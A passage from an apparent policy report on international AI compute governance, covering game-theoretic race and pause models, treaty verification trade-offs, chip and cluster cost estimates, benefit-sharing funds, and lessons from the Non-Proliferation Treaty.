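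Tariff penalties fail at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from the tariff stays the same. The same applies to a compute regime, where a chip embargo just strong enough to bring states into a registry may be far too weak to make them accept a cap on training runs.

Nordhaus also explains that his model has no side payments because bargaining over them can go on without end. Suppose three regions share a gain of 300 equally, and a majority can change the terms. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the cycle repeats. Bargaining over shared compute could also continue indefinitely unless the treaty fixes a sharing formula early.

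*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI, in which a coalition of democracies would make access to its members' markets depend on verifiable safety standards. Its reason is that better algorithms will gradually make controls on chips ineffective. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members, which a later section examines, is a precedent.

The climate analogy has several weaknesses. In Nordhaus's model, modest tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so members are willing to carry out the threat. A supplier that refuses to sell chips, by contrast, loses the sale. A chip embargo also hurts fewer states than a tariff does. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that there is only one club to join, and these assumptions may not hold for AI. Even for climate, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns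 that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### Races in which safety costs speed

The examples so far treat safety as a benefit that everyone shares. But if one of the two leading AI powers holds back, it may also help its rival to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, racers can have less incentive to be careful when first place is more valuable.

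Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to one inequality. In their model, two identical countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Exactly one of them will build it first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace, at which it pays less attention to risk.

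- Coming first is worth A, and coming second is worth B.
- A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

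(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than that, the race becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold is c = 2. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium because the full loss occurs in the model as soon as one country accelerates, so the other avoids none of it by holding back. Each country therefore needs evidence of its rival's restraint, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

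In another version of the model, the race lasts many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A regime is therefore easier to build while both sides think AGI is far off, though that may also be when they see the least need for one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the two states differ in capability, and let a catastrophe be worse than defeat. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. A racing state that wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause as well when

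C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1.

Here r is the 15% risk, q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. With W = 1 (the winner takes everything) and σ = 0.1, two evenly matched states will keep to a mutual pause if each thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause while its rival races, a state would have to rate a catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two figures, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

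A state that is behind is harder to satisfy because racing is its best hope of catching up. If its rival has an 88% chance of winning, the lower figure rises from 1.6 to about 3.6. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in a laboratory race, where people chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, and does so safely. A pause here therefore resembles slow, careful development more than a halt lasting decades, which would postpone the benefits for everyone. The thresholds for a long moratorium would probably be higher.

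In other models too, cooperation depends mainly on how dangerous the players think the race is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also risk great-power war and loss of control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, study two firms that share a risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, though hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

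These models are more compatible than their titles suggest. Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how leaders weigh the danger against the prize, which can't be determined mathematically.

### How long a pause can last

An agreement also has to hold when its members are later tempted to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two blocs to compare possible agreements by how much the first bloc to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. In the model, an agreement is more stable when this gain is smaller.

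*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how the advantage changes over time. In its model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI and to pay for monitoring. (Finke uses an estimate of about seven months for the American lead over China.) In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from cheating successfully, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. The argument has four steps.

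1. A cheat that the other side catches in time falls back to the open race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of this is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.
2. The monitors have to reach that 32% within the response window, the time in which the other side can still react usefully. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.
3. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed price of monitoring, the window has to be at least 6.9 months.
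4. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. The follower needs 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

The window becomes too short in month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

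None of these dates is a forecast. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The mechanism, in which a growing stock of chips shortens the window, is more credible than the dates. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. By the same equations, the window would stop shrinking if the stock stopped growing. A limit on new chips might therefore sustain a pause better than a limit on training alone.

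Gan also finds that fear of catastrophe can make a pause harder to enforce. In one version of the model, an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than resume the race, even after catching the follower cheating, so the follower has no punishment to fear. An agreement becomes possible only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it lasts until month 10.4. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, more fear always favours a pause, because a frightened state does not want to race. The results differ because in Gan's model each side still hopes to profit from cheating, so fear that persuades governments to negotiate may not be enough to make them comply.

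### Monitoring that reassures and monitoring that exposes

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) considers what inspectors might learn. In their model, one state could arm, and another would respond by arming too or by attacking. An agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the inspecting state is likely enough to detect cheating. The security requirement is that inspections do not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

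An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that reassures one side, t, is no more than the most that is safe for the other, u (t ≤ u). If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on safe monitoring, and some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In this model, states fail to control arms because the monitoring that would overcome their distrust is itself dangerous, not because of distrust alone.

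Coe and Vaynman support this with three groups of cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these cases account for nearly 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases deliberately, so they are better evidence that the trade-off can block an agreement than of how often it does.

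For compute, the severity of the trade-off depends on what the regime requires of states. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material, which is done in a few large, slow plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could be done quickly at many military bases. The second ban needs much more intrusive inspection. Declaring large data centres is like the first ban, since such sites are hard to hide. A cap on training is harder to verify, because inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing, and the same buildings may hold model weights, customers' files and military work. Verification is hardest under a limit as low as the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues propose, because that many chips would fit in an ordinary office.

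Monitoring therefore has to be cheap enough to meet Gan's condition and reveal little enough to meet Coe and Vaynman's, and an agreement can meet one condition without meeting the other.

### Unequal states

States differ enormously in size, and this changes who is willing to start. If four of the states in the ten-state example merge into one, joining costs the large state 4 × 3 = 12 but makes each of its four parts safer by 4, a benefit of 16. It therefore gains 4 overall, even if it joins alone. Each of the six small states still loses 2 by joining, so they still have a reason to free-ride, but it is no longer true that no state will start.

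This argument assumes that a state's share of the danger matches its share of the costs. The United States has about seven-tenths of the world's AI compute but far less than seven-tenths of the world's people to protect. Suppose that a state bears seven units of cost and has two and a half units of the stakes. Joining alone would cost it 21 and gain it only 7 × 2.5 = 17.5, so it would not join. A state that owns most of the chips therefore may not lead.

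Inequality among states that would not start alone also affects the size of the penalty needed. Tariffs bring in most of Nordhaus's 15 unequal regions, but some are much harder to persuade. The European Union joins in 83% of the cases with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa's economy uses a lot of carbon, so it must pay heavily either to comply or to stay out. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a small, rich host state with very large data centres.

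Between the two leading powers, a large gap can make an agreement easier to keep. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up. An agreement requires at least 6.9 months, so it cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a race is most likely when the states are nearly equal. Their model has only two players, and they expect more players to make a pause harder.

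### Two competing chip suppliers

Conditional chip access is a much weaker incentive to join if a second supplier sells without conditions. In the worked example with nine other members, access to chips is worth 4.5. A state will stay out if it can get more than 5/9 of that value, about 56%, from the rival supplier. The rival's chips can be worse, as long as the difference is worth less to the state than the burden of membership.

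A payment large enough to outbid smugglers may not solve this for long, because the rival government can pay too. If the regime offers a host state 0.2 to join, the rival can offer 0.3 in cheap chips or loans to stay out, and host states would have reason to encourage the bidding.

Both suppliers could instead insist on the same conditions, which would reduce the outside option to smuggled, rented and home-made chips. But each could then win customers by quietly relaxing its terms, so the suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma of their own unless they value the extra sales less than the safety they would lose. In Nordhaus's simple coalition model without penalties, states of different sizes form stable pairs, the largest with the second-largest. A pact between two suppliers is therefore much more plausible than a spontaneous agreement among dozens of buyers, though the model leaves out military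 rivalry. If the two suppliers are the United States and China, each would also need a way to check the other's chip sales.

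## Economic estimates: what chips, cloud access and aid are worth to a state

The ten-state example used invented payoffs, but market prices can replace some of them. A designer needs to know what each inducement costs the giver and what it is worth to the receiver, because inducements work best when they are worth much more than they cost. Chips, cloud rentals and electricity have market prices, but what a government would concede in return for them is far less certain. A vote on how others use AI has no market price.

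### Compute, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three motives for sharing. The first is to speed up growth in poorer countries. The second is to support technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, where the giver wants something in return, such as compliance with safety standards or help enforcing export controls. A compute regime depends on the third motive, but recipients mostly care about growth and self-determination.

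A giver can share three kinds of thing, each with its own obstacles.

- Compute. States can pool machines and allocate time on them, or subsidise cloud rental. Chips do little without electricity, data and skilled people, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were staying there in 2022. Leading states are also reluctant to part with a scarce strategic resource.
- Access to models. Companies can charge poorer countries less, governments can subsidise use, and developers can release models for anyone to download. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.
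- Money. Companies or governments can share profits or tax revenue through cash transfers, a global fund or shares in AI companies. Receivers can spend cash on whatever they need most. But company directors have duties to shareholders, and voters rarely favour generous aid: only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

The best form of aid depends on the receiver's aims. A government that wants growth may prefer cash, while one that wants self-determination will probably ask for chips on its own soil. Compute and model access suit the regime better in one respect, because members can withdraw them from a state that breaks the rules but can't take back cash it has already spent.

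### When sharing benefits means sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, separates benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, whereas power sharing shifts it by giving the receiver significant technology, military capability or control over decisions. The boundary is blurry, and the terms of an offer often determine which side it falls on. A medical model, or a general model at least a generation behind the newest, counts as a benefit if the giver monitors its use and can cut off access. Unmonitored access to the most powerful model counts as power sharing, as does a real vote on whether to deploy it, rather than just a seat on an advisory group.

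A state asked to abandon its own frontier programme has good reason to demand power, because the giver could revoke other benefits once the state depends on them. Suppose that China stops developing advanced AI in return for yearly payments and access to American models. If American AI then pulls far ahead, the United States will need less from China and could stop paying, and China would have no up-to-date programme to fall back on. According to the essay, China might even prefer to attack American data centres before the gap became decisive.

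Two states can both become richer, but they cannot both gain power relative to each other, so a state that shares power must give up some of its own. The United States would probably consider this only for a state whose restraint it badly needed, which in practice means China. It is also unclear whether either side could make such promises believable.

Large data centres can also shift power to the states that host them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that a country hosting even a few percent of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. By that standard, the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would transfer power to its host, while a small cluster for a country's universities would benefit the country without giving it such leverage.

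### What a data centre abroad is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips in each of ten countries. They assume the chips initially rent for $10 an hour, are busy 70% of the time and last four years. They add up twelve years of income and costs, discount them at about 6% a year, and add a final value of eight times average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The total for a site in the United States is roughly $10 billion.

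| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | $172 million |

Delay matters more than any other cost in the model. A site takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE site is worth 3.5% more than the American one. These figures leave out the war with Iran, and in a scenario with a prolonged war, the UAE site is worth 7.8% less.

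A compute regime could therefore attract members by offering them faster export licences, which would cost suppliers very little. If a licence is what is delaying a 100-megawatt data centre, receiving it a year earlier could be worth about half a billion dollars. By the same calculation, a three-month delay costs as much as a substantial tariff, so inspections should not be slow. The UAE's 3.5% advantage is only about $350 million, so a compute haven might not have to offer much to attract a developer away from a member state.

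However, the model estimates what a site is worth to the company that owns it. The host government gets only part of this, through taxes, jobs and bargaining power, and it may give some of that away. India's 20-year tax holiday, for example, could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also assume equal revenue in every country, although a 5% rise in revenue would increase a site's value by 8.5%, more than enough to change the ranking. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States.

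### A public cluster of 1,000 chips

Most compute-poor states would start much smaller. One might, for example, buy 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for its universities, hospitals and start-ups. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, estimated in April 2026 that each chip cost $30,000 to $50,000. Assuming $40,000 per chip and another 25% for servers, networking and storage, the equipment would cost $50 million.

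The Carnegie paper's figures for a large site in Texas imply about two kilowatts per chip, so a cluster of about 1,000 chips would need about two megawatts. THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* describes African plans for 900 megawatts of data centres at an estimated $9 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the building for the cluster would cost about $20 million.

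| Item | Arithmetic | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other equipment | $50 million over 4 years | $12.5 million |
| Building and cooling | $20 million over 15 years | $1.3 million |
| Electricity | 2,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.15 | $2.6 million |
| Maintenance and spares | 5% of $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Staff | 20 people × $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| Interest | Loans at 10% | $4.6 million |
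| Total | | $24.7 million |

The electricity price (twice the Carnegie paper's American figure), maintenance, staffing and interest rate are assumptions, but the chip price affects the total most. Across IntuitionLabs' range of chip prices, the total runs from about $20 million to $29 million a year. Doubling the electricity price again would add only $2.6 million.

Renting the same chips costs much more at present. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites a survey of 69 providers in which the median price of a B200 was $6.22 an hour in August 2026. A thousand of them running all year would cost

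1,000 × 8,760 × $6.22 ≈ $54.5 million.

The cloud company Nebius raised its price to $8.50 per chip-hour from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, renting 1,000 chips for a year would cost about $74 million. Permission to buy 1,000 chips could therefore be worth up to $30 million a year to a state that can rent chips but not import them. The true value is probably lower, because large customers on long contracts pay less than these hourly rates, and a renter can stop paying when the chips would be idle.

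The value of this permission also changes quickly. B200 rents rose 120% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If the median price rose at a similar rate, renting would have cost about $25 million a year in January, the same as owning, and permission to buy would have been worth almost nothing. If a treaty had promised each member a fixed sum for cloud rental, that sum would have lost more than half its purchasing power. Promising a fixed number of chip-hours instead would have protected the receivers but more than doubled the givers' costs.

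Even current prices are uncertain. *What does a B300 cost?* explains that buyers of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cannot see what others paid. S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for commodities, launched daily estimates of American chip rental prices only in late 2026.

A cluster of this size could adapt existing models to local languages and run them for public services, but it would not make its owner a frontier developer. On the assumptions used earlier, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, which is less than a hundredth of what the Oracle cluster could do and far below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the superintelligence treaty in about 13 days, so inspectors would have to monitor even this modest form of aid under that treaty.

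The cost to donors would be small. Giving a cluster to each of the 118 countries outside the main discussions on AI governance would cost about $2.9 billion a year in total. The clusters would need 118,000 chips, fewer than Oracle plans to put in a single cluster.

### Measuring the outside option

The ten-state example showed that a regime could fail if outsiders got 60% of the value of membership elsewhere instead of 50%. Nobody has measured real outside options that precisely, and they vary with what a state wants to do.

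A state that wants to use AI can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so they probably trail the best American models by about seven months, the estimated American lead over China. Running them is affordable. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 chips at $1.41 per million tokens (fragments of words), using a large cloud company's costs. At that rate, a government service that processed a billion tokens a day would cost about $515,000 a year. A seven-month lag might matter a great deal to an agency defending against cyberattacks, though it hardly matters to a tax office.

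Western policy could make the Chinese models more attractive. *La Chine propose l'IA gratuitement* (Nic007, 2026) reported in June that China was promoting downloadable models to developing countries while the G7 discussed limiting the most advanced American models to trusted partners. If the G7 restricts them, access will become a stronger inducement for states that want to qualify, but states that expect to be refused will have more reason to build their services on Chinese models.

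A state that wants to train large models or host large data centres has much weaker alternatives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's 2026 output of AI chips at only 1–2% of America's. China could probably spare enough to equip some small public clusters, but it could not fill the Abu Dhabi campus. Conditional chip access should therefore be a much stronger inducement for host states than for compute-poor ones.

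Price gaps are one way to measure how much chip controls hurt buyers. In China, a seller quoted 3.4 million yuan for a server with H100 chips in September 2026, or $486,000 at about seven yuan to the dollar, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) gives $250,000 to $320,000 for an eight-chip H100 server on the open market, so the Chinese price was 50–95% higher. Taxes and dealers' margins may explain part of the gap.

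Export controls may have made it more expensive to own chips in China without making it more expensive to rent them. One Chinese customer expected to rent servers with the newer H200 chips for 134,000 yuan a month each, or about $3.30 per chip-hour if each server holds eight chips. The median in Akash Network's figures is $4.47, but that is for hourly rental, not a monthly contract. Two quotes are weak evidence, as SMM itself cautions about the server price. But a regular survey of such price gaps in several countries would show whether an embargo was working, and would cost little compared with the embargo.

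### Are chips a lasting bottleneck?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are becoming less useful as a bargaining tool, for three reasons. First, rising demand makes smuggling profitable and controls hard to enforce. Second, developers can improve models through better algorithms instead of more hardware. DeepSeek, for example, built competitive models at lower cost through better memory management and synthetic data. Third, AI competition between countries increasingly depends on how widely each country uses AI, and small models are good enough for many uses. Chatham House would add other controls, including thresholds on training compute, limits on the use of advanced models, and identity checks by cloud firms.

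However, large-scale training and use still require many chips. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. A developer with more chips can adopt the better algorithms too, so efficiency alone does not close the gap. Wider use also increases demand for chips, because even a free model needs hardware to run. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage of rentable chips in spring 2026 partly to the popularity of open models. By autumn, even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than they had in January. These rents should have fallen if better algorithms were making chips unimportant.

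Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of control over chips. High rents show that chips are valuable, but not that withholding them will stop a state from reaching a particular capability. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today will need fewer than 40 in three years, so an embargo meant to prevent that capability would soon fail. An offer of chips in return for membership would keep its value as long as demand grew faster than supply. Chatham House's argument is therefore a better objection to export bans than to conditional chip access.

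### Capacity funds

Several funds already aim to expand AI capacity. Dividing each fund's budget by $24.7 million, the yearly cost of a 1,000-chip cluster, shows roughly how many years of such a cluster it could fund.

- Current AI, a foundation that France helped to launch in February 2025, had $400 million, according to Fortune (2025). That would run 16 clusters for one year.
- The UN Development Programme and the African Development Bank want to mobilise $1 billion a year for ten years through their "AI 10 Billion" initiative, as allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* reports. This would pay for about 40 clusters if they spent it on nothing else. They plan to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.
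- The Africa AI Council has proposed a fund that THD's headline puts at $2.5 billion, enough to run about 100 clusters for a year. But the $1 billion that THD itemises would go to investment funds, co-investment, innovation contests and technical assistance.
- Seven European states are considering a pool of 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. That equals about 11,400 chips running without a break.

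These sums mix public money, private investment and computing time, and much of the money is still a target and has not been paid in. The sponsors want growth, research and skills, not participation in a compute regime. Aid without conditions leaves a state better off if it refuses to join, which weakens any offer that does carry conditions. A regime's designers could ask existing funds to favour members, but the funds would then have to turn away some of the people they exist to help.

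The revenue from a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism, an idea from France, would depend on what the 1% applied to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. One percent of that would be $6.7 billion, more than twice the cost of the 118 clusters. American companies would pay nearly all of it, so the idea would need the US government's consent. Ordinary aid budgets look like a less promising source of money. Focus 2030, which follows development finance, reports that France's main aid programme could fall to €3.3 billion in 2027, half its 2024 level.

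### Dependence, dangerous capability and wasted payments

Benefits can leave the receiver more dependent on the giver. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect such benefits to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China unless poorer countries gain bargaining power. They point to global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't get a fair share of the resulting products. Dennis and colleagues add that a giver might require receivers to use only its own cloud services, or suddenly withdraw support that their plans depend on.

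This risk is difficult to remove because benefits help enforce rules only if givers can withdraw them. A compromise would be to let givers cut off benefits only when an independent body decides that a member has broken the rules. Receivers could also use several suppliers, as Chatham House recommends for countries worried about unpredictable American policy.

Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities, since more people with access to powerful models might use them for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering access through monitored connections and having cloud firms check that customers do not use shared compute for high-risk training. Transferring technology to a rival also risks a race, since races are more likely between near-equals. Cash or medical tools would be safer gifts to a rival than algorithms or chips.

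Finally, givers may pay for something that would have happened anyway. Markets already spread some of AI's benefits. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 and similar models hundreds of millions of times. Some states would also join a regime without payment. Suppose all 118 countries accept a free cluster in return for joining, but 80 would have joined regardless. The $2.9 billion a year then adds only 38 members, at about $77 million each instead of $25 million.

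Governments that would join for nothing have no reason to admit it, so a sponsor cannot identify them by asking. If it pays only the first states to join, much of the money will go to the most willing, but if it saves the money for reluctant states, others will learn to hold out for an offer. Paying early is probably the better choice where membership has a tipping point.

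## Case histories: the nuclear, ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Past treaties show what governments have accepted. Three are especially relevant to a compute regime because each ties a state's duties to trade in particular goods: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT, 1968), the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer (1987) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). Almost every state now belongs to all three.

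| Treaty | In force | Members | Some of the later joiners, in order | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1970 | 191 in 2015, counting North Korea | West Germany 1975, Japan 1976, South Africa 1991, China and France 1992, Ukraine 1994, Argentina 1995, Brazil 1998, Cuba 2002 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 57 in June 1990, 170 in September 1999 | China 1991, South Korea and India 1992, Iraq 2008, Timor-Leste 2009 | No UN member |
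| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 143 in April 2001, 193 in October 2018 | Libya 2004, Iraq 2009, Syria 2013, Myanmar and Angola 2015 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |

### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, and all other members promise never to acquire any. Three articles set out each side's obligations.

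- Article III obliges non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. It also contains the export condition that Belfield borrows for chips: a non-nuclear state can buy nuclear goods only if safeguards cover the material.
- Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and asks those who can help to do so, especially in developing countries.
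- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets deadlines for safeguards (Article III) but not for sharing peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) or for disarmament (Article VI). A non-nuclear state that joins today must open talks with the IAEA by the day it joins, and its safeguards must be in force within 18 months. Articles IV and VI also specify no amounts, so the state has little basis for showing that others have fallen short. Compute-poor states joining an AI regime could reasonably ask that promised benefits be stated in chip-hours, with delivery dates.

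The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks compliance by auditing records, counting material and visiting sites. For decades it concentrated on what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but binds only states that accept it.

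Article III also set lighter conditions for non-members. A member had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, whereas a non-member could buy a reactor and accept safeguards on that reactor's fuel alone. This gap closed only in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974, agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Most states had joined the treaty by then, so the stricter condition cannot explain why they did. A compute regime would repeat the mistake if it let non-members buy a cluster and accept inspection of that cluster alone, while members had to open every site.

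### Alliances, pressure and changes of government

The NPT took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. This minimum-participation clause named the indispensable members, and the ten-state example suggested that a compute regime might need a similar one.

Many states that could have built a bomb were already protected by the United States or the Soviet Union, and neither superpower wanted more nuclear states. West Germany and Japan, which relied on American forces for their defence, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and 1970, and each took about six years to ratify it. South Korea ratified in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to give up a plan to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The Soviet Union discouraged its own allies from seeking weapons, and pushed North Korea to join in 1985 by offering it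 power reactors.

Guarantees outside an alliance were weaker. In 1968 the UN Security Council welcomed promises to help any non-nuclear member of the NPT threatened with nuclear attack, but that help depended on the council, where nuclear powers hold vetoes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It joined the NPT in December 1994, on the day Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Any state asked to give up a strategic capability in return for a written assurance can now consider what happened to Ukraine.

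Some of the most important holdouts from the nuclear treaty changed their minds for domestic reasons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991, as apartheid was ending and Soviet and Cuban influence in the region was fading. Argentina and Brazil joined after their military governments had ended and they had begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites. An outside sponsor could hardly have bought these changes, though the treaty gave new governments a way to make them official.

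Alliances could help again with Japan and South Korea, but they offer nothing to China and would probably not persuade a host state that gets its security elsewhere.

### North Korea and India

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, more than six years after the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium, North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In a 1994 deal, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's nuclear program. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

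Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it states which "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. It does not require the departing member to return any equipment or material. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to hand over or disable its clusters, which would close this gap in the treaty text. But such a clause would have worked in North Korea's case only if someone had been willing to enforce it against a state that could shell Seoul.

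India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to others. Because it stayed out, India had very limited access to foreign reactors and uranium for years. Then the United States, which wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China, asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. The group's 45 members agreed by consensus in September 2008. India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards, accepted an Additional Protocol and repeated its pledge not to test. It kept its weapons, and the remaining reactors stayed outside inspection.

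The waiver gave a holdout most of what Article IV offers without the duty that other states had accepted in exchange, though its defenders could say that it put more reactors under inspection than isolation ever had. Members that had given up weapons in return for trade could see that a state with a large enough market might get the trade without doing so. Chip suppliers would be tempted to make similar exceptions whenever an important ally or customer refused the rules. A compute regime could make exceptions harder by requiring a vote of all members, whereas in 2008 the sellers decided among themselves.

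### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

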